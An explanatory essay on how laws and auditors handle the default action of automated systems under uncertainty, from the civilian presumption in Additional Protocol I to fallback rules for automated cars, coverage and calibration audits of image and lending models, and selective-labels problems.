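Legislatures and treaties can set a default for everyone, including people who never had a chance to negotiate. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, does this for war. Under Article 50(1), the parties to a conflict must consider a person a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52(3) sets a similar default for objects that normally have civilian uses, such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether they are contributing to military action.

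The duty falls on states and the people who conduct attacks, not on software, but it limits how they can use a targeting system. They can't treat an "unknown" label as permission to attack. A system that can only label someone "combatant" or "civilian", based on whichever scores higher, hides doubt that the law requires its users to consider. Attackers must also do everything feasible to check a target, and stop an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. An unidentified person near a legitimate target also counts as a civilian when commanders weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

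The protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the rule. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the presumption applied only where substantial doubt remained after assessing the available information, and did not override a commander's duty to protect troops. In 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked instead whether an attacker could reasonably believe, in the circumstances, that the person was a combatant. The United States has not ratified the protocol. It once denied in its military manual that customary law contained such a presumption, but in a 2023 revision it instructed commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

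Civilians lose their protection while they take part in the fighting, and lawyers also disagree about how to treat a civilian who may be doing so. A man with a rifle, for example, might be guarding his sheep. The wording of Article 50(1) covers doubt about whether he is a civilian, but not doubt about what he is doing. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that he should have the benefit of the doubt on both questions, but some military lawyers reject this for the second.

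The treaty doesn't include the number needed to turn the rule into a threshold. If an army attacked whenever the probability that someone was a combatant reached 90%, and chose that threshold to minimise expected harm, it would be treating killing a civilian as nine times as bad as sparing a combatant. At 99%, the ratio would be 99. Many lawyers would object to expressing the duty as a ratio at all, but software that acts on a score needs a threshold.

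A system's accuracy can also mislead people about how much doubt remains. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in a district are combatants, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of the combatants and 98% of the civilians. It will label 18 combatants and about 20 civilians as combatants. More than half of the people with that label are civilians, so the label alone leaves serious doubt about each of them.

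Article 50(1) sets part of the default but doesn't specify the threshold for applying it. It also places some of the risk on soldiers, since those who hold fire may face an enemy they failed to recognise.

### What the law requires of civilian systems

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes but regulates others that it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 15 requires these high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to do this. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

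The Act does not define the safe state for each system. If a credit model can't classify an applicant, a fail-safe plan could have it refuse the loan, approve a small one or ask an officer, with very different effects on the applicant. The developer makes much of this choice, and the lender decides who will oversee the system. The Act is more specific about certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

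These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation delayed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duties on human oversight. Another group of deadlines moved to August 2028, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the Act takes full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly bought time.

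The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle rules. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government's safety principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car that can ask a person to take over must give enough warning and be able to handle the situation safely if nobody responds. The 2024 Act doesn't specify whether that means stopping in the lane, pulling over or driving on to a safer place. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

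Since 2022, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has allowed an automated system to satisfy the requirement that every vehicle have a driver, if it complies with the relevant technical rules and national law. The convention leaves the choice of fallback to those rules.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways and similar roads, specifies a default action. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. The car slows down, normally in its lane, and is meant to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Later amendments also allow a lane change so that the car can stop somewhere safer.

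This rule can be specific because it applies only to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists. On a city street, a car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance. But a general duty to leave the lane after a collision would have required Cruise's car to make the movement that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

A law can also forbid the worst fallback without choosing among the others. Article 50(1) rules out attacking a person because their status is unclear, but lets a commander wait, look again or withdraw. A similar rule could bar a driverless car from moving after it hits something until the system or a person has established that nobody is underneath. Engineers could decide how to check, but they could not let the car drive on merely because it had failed to detect anyone.

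## How a default can be audited

A law against driving on after a collision protects people only if someone outside the car company can find out what its cars do. The same is true of the airline's promises about dogs. An auditor needs to know what a system does with unrecognised inputs, who bears the consequences, and whether that matches the operator's stated intent.

An auditor's access limits what they can learn. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) distinguishes auditing, in which a company trusts the checker with its training data, from certification, in which neither side trusts the other. A journalist or a customer can usually only submit inputs and observe the results.

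### The steps and the access they need

| Step | On the booking form | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every branch an unrecognised input can take | Trace low scores, missing labels and unanswered cases | Code and settings, or a test copy |
| 2. Feed in inputs from outside the categories | Upload boxers, cats and chairs | Permission to submit inputs and see the final action |
| 3. Measure coverage and selective risk, overall and by group | Compare owners of common and rarer dogs | Outputs, correct answers and group membership |
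| 4. Recover the implied cost ratio | Find where the form switches between actions | Scores, thresholds and outcomes near them |
| 5. Follow rejected cases to their final outcome | Find out which dogs flew | The clerk's records and a way to contact owners |
| 6. Compare the results with the operator's stated intention | Read the airline's policy | Dated internal documents |

An auditor who starts with accuracy figures will see only the branches that produced an answer. The booking form has at least five branches to look for: a low score, a photograph that fails the novelty test, a missing label after a server times out, a label the booking software does not recognise, and a clerk who never replies. The auditor can trigger each one on a test copy and see whether the booking goes through. An outsider can upload a damaged file but can't easily make the airline's server time out.

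For step 2, the auditor should try several kinds of unknown and report the results for each separately. If the form rejects all 300 pictures of furniture, the auditor can be 95% confident that it accepts at most about 1% of such pictures (3 divided by the number of tests). That result gives no information about boxers. Nobody can sample every kind of unknown, so the report should also list the kinds the auditor did not try.

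A random sample of photographs that the live form accepted may contain unknowns that nobody had thought of, but if only one accepted photograph in 500 shows an unlisted breed, the auditor has to look at about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Step 3 is less precise for small groups. Suppose the airline has promised that no group's coverage will be more than 10 percentage points below the overall figure of 90%. In a sample of 40 owners of rarer dogs, the form covered 28 of them, or 70%. With so few owners, the group's true coverage could plausibly be from 55% to 82%, which means a gap of 8 to 35 points. The auditor has good evidence of a gap, but not quite enough to show that the airline broke its promise.

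*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends testing whether a gap exceeds a stated tolerance. Many existing methods test only whether the gap differs from zero, so with enough data they would flag a half-point gap that nobody objects to. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for medical risk models, flags groups that are too small to test and warns that a weak estimate is not evidence that there is no disparity.

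In step 4, a form that can abstain has two thresholds, and they reveal two value choices. Under Chow's rule, the lower one is *d*/C_FN and the upper one is 1 − *d*/C_FP. Let C_FP be 1. If the auditor finds that the form switches at 0.10 and 0.60, then

*d* = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, and C_FN = 0.40 / 0.10 = 4.

The form therefore treats a snub-nosed dog in the hold as four times as bad as a wrongly refused booking. If the airline has announced a ratio of 9, it should explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the scores are too high. If only 4.4% of the dogs with a score of 0.10 are snub-nosed, the form's ratio is about 9.

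To follow rejected cases, the auditor draws a random sample of them and finds out how long each owner waited, what the clerk decided and whether the dog flew. The sample has to include owners who gave up. For the final comparison, the auditor should use documents written before the audit, because an airline that has seen its results can easily decide afterwards that they were what it wanted.

### A coverage audit of three image models

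In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) report an audit of the kind that step 3 requires. They tested three models that match pictures with written descriptions: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the LAION-2B dataset, and SigLIP. They kept the models frozen, without any further training.

The audit compared two confidence scores. The margin is the highest raw score minus the second highest (Jones and colleagues define "margin" differently). The maximum logit is the highest raw score. For the chair with raw scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the margin is 2 and the maximum logit is 3.

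The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of unlabelled calibration images and a set of labelled test images, and record its answers and confidence scores.
2. For each score, find the threshold at which the model answers the desired share of the calibration images, such as 80%.
3. Apply that threshold to the test images, and calculate coverage and selective risk for everyone and for each group.
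4. Withhold the worst group's error rate if the model answered fewer than 25 images from any group.
5. Resample the test images within each group 2,000 times to see how much the results could vary by chance.
6. Mix the margin with increasing amounts of random noise, and check whether any mixture does as well as the other score.

Sahoo and colleagues fixed their settings before the final test, so they could not choose the settings that looked best afterwards. They disclose that they had already run the Waterbirds test images once while checking their software, and say they changed no settings as a result.

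The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, which gives four groups. NICO++ has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass, rock and dim light. These are the results when the researchers aimed for 80% coverage:

| Images | Model | Coverage gap: margin | Coverage gap: maximum logit | Error rate: margin | Error rate: maximum logit |
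|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 points | 4.2 points | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Waterbirds | LAION CLIP | 22.0 points | 4.0 points | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| Waterbirds | SigLIP | 15.6 points | 6.2 points | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| NICO++ | OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 points | 6.4 points | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| NICO++ | LAION CLIP | 7.3 points | 4.7 points | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| NICO++ | SigLIP | 9.6 points | 5.3 points | 1.9% | 5.8% |

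With the margin, OpenAI CLIP classified 80% of all Waterbirds images but only 67% of those in the group it classified least often. With the maximum logit, it classified about 76% of that group but made more errors overall, a trade someone might reasonably accept.

The same change had much worse results on NICO++, where it increased the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points and did not narrow OpenAI CLIP's coverage gap. An auditor who had tested only Waterbirds might have recommended a score that does harm elsewhere, so an audit has to use inputs like those the operator receives.

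The comparison with noise is needed because abstaining at random would also equalise abstention rates across groups, but it would ignore the information about which answers are likely to be wrong. A smaller gap therefore counts in a method's favour only if adding noise could not have achieved it at the same error rate. On Waterbirds, the maximum logit had an error rate 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than a noisy margin with the same gap. On NICO++, a noisy margin matched or beat the maximum logit on both gap and error rate for OpenAI CLIP, and for the other two models the maximum logit was within 0.4 points of the noise results.

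Sahoo and colleagues also give a formula that would help an auditor who can see the scores but doesn't know the threshold. Averaged over all possible levels of coverage, a group's shortfall is

(1 − π) × (½ − *A*),

where π is the group's share of all inputs and *A* is the chance that a random member of the group scores higher than a random non-member. If owners of rarer dogs are 20% of customers and *A* is 0.3, their average shortfall is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percentage points. At the threshold the airline actually uses, it could be larger or smaller.

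Both scores need only the model's outputs, so an outsider who can see raw scores could repeat most of this audit. However, the groups were backgrounds and settings, and the researchers warn against treating the results as evidence about fairness to people.

### Uncertainty as an excuse

A coverage audit can show that a model is less certain about some people, but not whether the operator caused this. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. It trains its model to keep giving the right answer about these people, but with low confidence. The lender then declines to decide because the model is "uncertain", and sends them into a slow review or asks for more paperwork. Many applicants give up, and the regulator sees few refusals.

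The researchers tested this on several datasets. In the loan data, they targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements. In the face data, where the model estimated ages, they targeted white men.

| Data | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy before and after | Average calibration error before and after | Calibration error at the targeted confidence level |
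|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Incomes | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Faces | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |

An auditor can detect the manipulation by checking calibration, because the model is right far more often than its stated confidence implies. Checking accuracy alone would not reveal it. To measure calibration, the auditor runs the model on a reference dataset with known answers, groups the predictions by confidence range, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. The average calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each group.

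That average can stay low even when the model is poorly calibrated for a small group. Suppose a lender's model is perfectly calibrated on 950 of 1,000 reference applicants, but reports 60% confidence for the other 50 and is correct on 94% of them. The error in that confidence range is 0.34, but the average is 50/1,000 × 0.34, or 0.017. Confidential Guardian therefore requires the error in every range to stay within a tolerance set by the auditor.

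Choosing the tolerance is also a value judgement. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that 0.01 to 0.03 might be a realistic allowance for the average error. If an audit limited only the average error, to 0.03, the manipulated loan and income models would pass, while the face model would fail even without manipulation.

The auditor also needs to know that the confidence figures are real, but the lender may not want to reveal its model. The lender can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. It first commits to a model, which keeps the model hidden but prevents the lender from changing it later. It then proves that the confidence figures came from that model and that every range is within the tolerance, and the auditor learns nothing else about the model.

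The proof took 0.42 seconds per loan application on a laptop, or about an hour for the 9,000 applications in the reference data. For the face model, the researchers estimated 333 seconds per image. At that rate, one machine would need 18 days for the 4,741 reference images.

Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed test as a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove bad intent, because models are often miscalibrated by accident. A passed test is worth little if the reference data leave out the people the operator targeted, and detection became less reliable as the researchers removed such people from the data. Milder manipulation is also harder to detect, but it helps the operator less because the targeted people no longer stand out from everyone else.

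Some misuse would not affect calibration. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a model ranks cases. A model that gave every applicant the same score, equal to the average repayment rate, would be calibrated but useless for choosing whom to review. Similarly, a lender that deliberately kept poor records on one group could pass a calibration check, because its model would be genuinely uncertain about that group's members. Requiring the lender to prove that it trained its model properly might expose some other abuses, but Rabanser and colleagues say such proofs are feasible only for simple models.

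Cryptographic audits have a wider weakness, because a proof covers only the data in the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) classifies six of nine published schemes as at least partly vulnerable for this reason, and recommends fresh test data that are independent of the model.

### When the operator recognises the auditor

Without such a proof, an auditor has to trust that the operator treats test cases like any others. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The library then looked cleaner to the regulators, although Meta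 had not begun checking advertisements systematically.

An operator can change the result of a small audit by altering very few answers. To hide a difference between two groups, it has to alter at least *g* × *n* answers, where *g* is the amount by which the difference exceeds the permitted level and *n* is the size of the smaller group in the test. With 400 test cases split evenly between the groups, hiding an excess of one percentage point can take as few as two changed answers.

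The auditor can include some cases whose real answers it already knows, perhaps because an ordinary customer submitted them earlier. Suppose 20 of the 400 cases are of this kind and the operator cannot tell which. The auditor then has about a 10% chance of catching at least one altered answer if the operator alters two, and an 88% chance if it alters 40.

Godinot and colleagues would make the operator answer a much larger set of cases, then use cryptography to let the auditor read some of the answers without the operator learning which ones. The operator would have to falsify many more answers to hide the same difference, and would be more likely to get caught. The procedure requires a regulator that can impose it, and it covers only the model's answers, so an airline that recognised the auditor's photographs could still send them to its best clerk.

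### Outcomes that nobody observes

Auditors often can't follow up rejected cases, because a refusal prevents the event that would show whether it was right. A lender never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the booking form example, the clerk can establish the breed of a dog the airline refused, but nobody can find out whether the dog would have fallen ill in the hold.

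Fairness figures can become meaningless when a lender can identify creditworthy people only among those it approved. A common test, equality of opportunity, compares the share of creditworthy people in each group who get a loan. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who would repay, and the lender approves 80 of them in one group and 40 in the other. The true gap is 40 percentage points, but the lender measures an approval rate of 100% in both groups because it counts only the creditworthy people it approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a gap measured this way is always zero.

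Accuracy figures can be just as misleading. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, whether a patient would get a stent or a bypass. The training data covered only patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive test. Among such patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients without the test, the AUROC for a major cardiovascular event within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, so the models tended to rank patients who went on to have an event as safer than those who did not.

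The researchers' explanation is that doctors send someone with a normal ECG for the test when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore accompany hidden disease, and the models learn a link that does not hold for other patients. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups have different outcomes. But models trained to detect specific kinds of heart attack did much better on the untested patients, with an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709. Schubert and colleagues advise, whenever possible, testing a model outside the group that supplied its labels.

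According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data may support only a range of possible results when the original decision-maker saw something that is not in the records. An auditor can still report that range. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants and 6 of them fail to repay. An auditor who knows nothing about the other 40 can conclude only that between 6% and 46% of all 100 would fail to repay if approved.

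Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, narrows the range by assuming a limit on how much the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and unobserved people with the same recorded characteristics. If all 100 applicants look alike on paper and the limit is a factor of 3, between 3.6% and 25% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and the overall rate is between 7.4% and 16%. The data cannot show whether 3 is the right limit, so the auditor has to state and defend it.

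Mansouri examined 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an online lender. Of these, 180,903 had a recorded credit score below 660, and none led to a loan. LendingClub would learn little about these applicants, however many loans it made to people with higher scores.

Sometimes the missing outcomes exist elsewhere, for example when a patient went to another hospital. Mansouri hid some known loan outcomes and tested which ones were most worth recovering. Recovering about 16% of them, chosen for how much they would reduce the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty. Choosing outcomes at random removed 16%.

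*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) notes that a refused applicant's outcome does not exist unless someone sets up a separate way to observe it. A lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see who repays. An airline that refuses to carry pugs in the hold can't run the same test, because it would endanger the dogs. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead uses experts' guesses for patients whose recovery nobody could observe because of decisions about their treatment. Such guesses are better than leaving the patients out, but they may contain the same mistakes as the original decisions.

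### Reasons on paper

An operator's written reason for a default may not be the actual reason, as with the lender's "uncertain". Godinot and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations of a model's behaviour concealed discrimination.

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing what it mentions. If the form rejects a photograph as too dark, the auditor can submit a brighter copy. If the form rejects that too, darkness was not the whole reason. Sahoo and colleagues ran a similar test with 23,176 composite pictures, keeping the bird the same and replacing the background. For OpenAI CLIP, switching between land and water changed the margin 1.67 times as much as switching between two backgrounds of the same type. The margin therefore seems to depend partly on whether the bird matches its surroundings. Without the same-type switches, the researchers could not have ruled out that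 any edit would change the margin as much.

The reason for a threshold is harder to test, but the dates when it was changed can help. Suppose the airline says it chose its threshold to protect dogs, but it raised the threshold each time the check-in desk lost a clerk. Staffing is then the more likely explanation, and the auditor needs the staff rota as well as the code to find it. A sincere reason can also be wrong, which is why Pollack and colleagues had their kidney system's rules compared with the clinical literature.

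### A public record of a default

An audit is easier if the operator wrote down its choices when it made them. A public record should state the default, the judgement behind it, the measured results and what the operator does not know. For the booking form, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Breed check on the booking form, version 12, 1 November 2026 |
| Categories | Labrador, dachshund, pug, bulldog |
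| Unrecognised inputs | Photographs with a 4.4% to 60% chance of showing a snub-nosed dog, and any that fail the novelty test |
| Fallback action | A clerk decides |
| If no clerk replies | The form blocks the booking 24 hours before departure and refunds the owner; this happened in 2% of cases |
| Error costs | One snub-nosed dog in the hold is as bad as nine wrongly refused bookings; a handover costs 0.4 of a refused booking |
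| Who decided, and why | The head of animal transport, on 3 March 2026, after consulting vets and dog owners; the minutes are public |
| Coverage | 90% overall; 70% for rarer dogs (280 of 400, plausible range 65% to 74%), which breaks the airline's 10-point limit |
| Tests with unknowns | The form accepted none of 300 pictures of furniture, but labelled 36 of 300 boxers as Labradors; nobody tested puppies |
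| Outcomes not known | Whether refused dogs would have come to harm; what happened to owners who gave up |
| Last change | On 1 November 2026, the lower threshold fell from 10% to 4.4%, because an audit found that the old one implied a cost ratio of 4 |
| Appeals | Owners can ask a second clerk to review a refusal |

Few airlines would volunteer the entries on rarer dogs and boxers, so a regulator would probably have to require the record. The regulator could then check entries at random, for example by uploading another 300 pictures of boxers. This would take far less work than repeating the whole audit, and the airline would not know in advance which entry the regulator would check.
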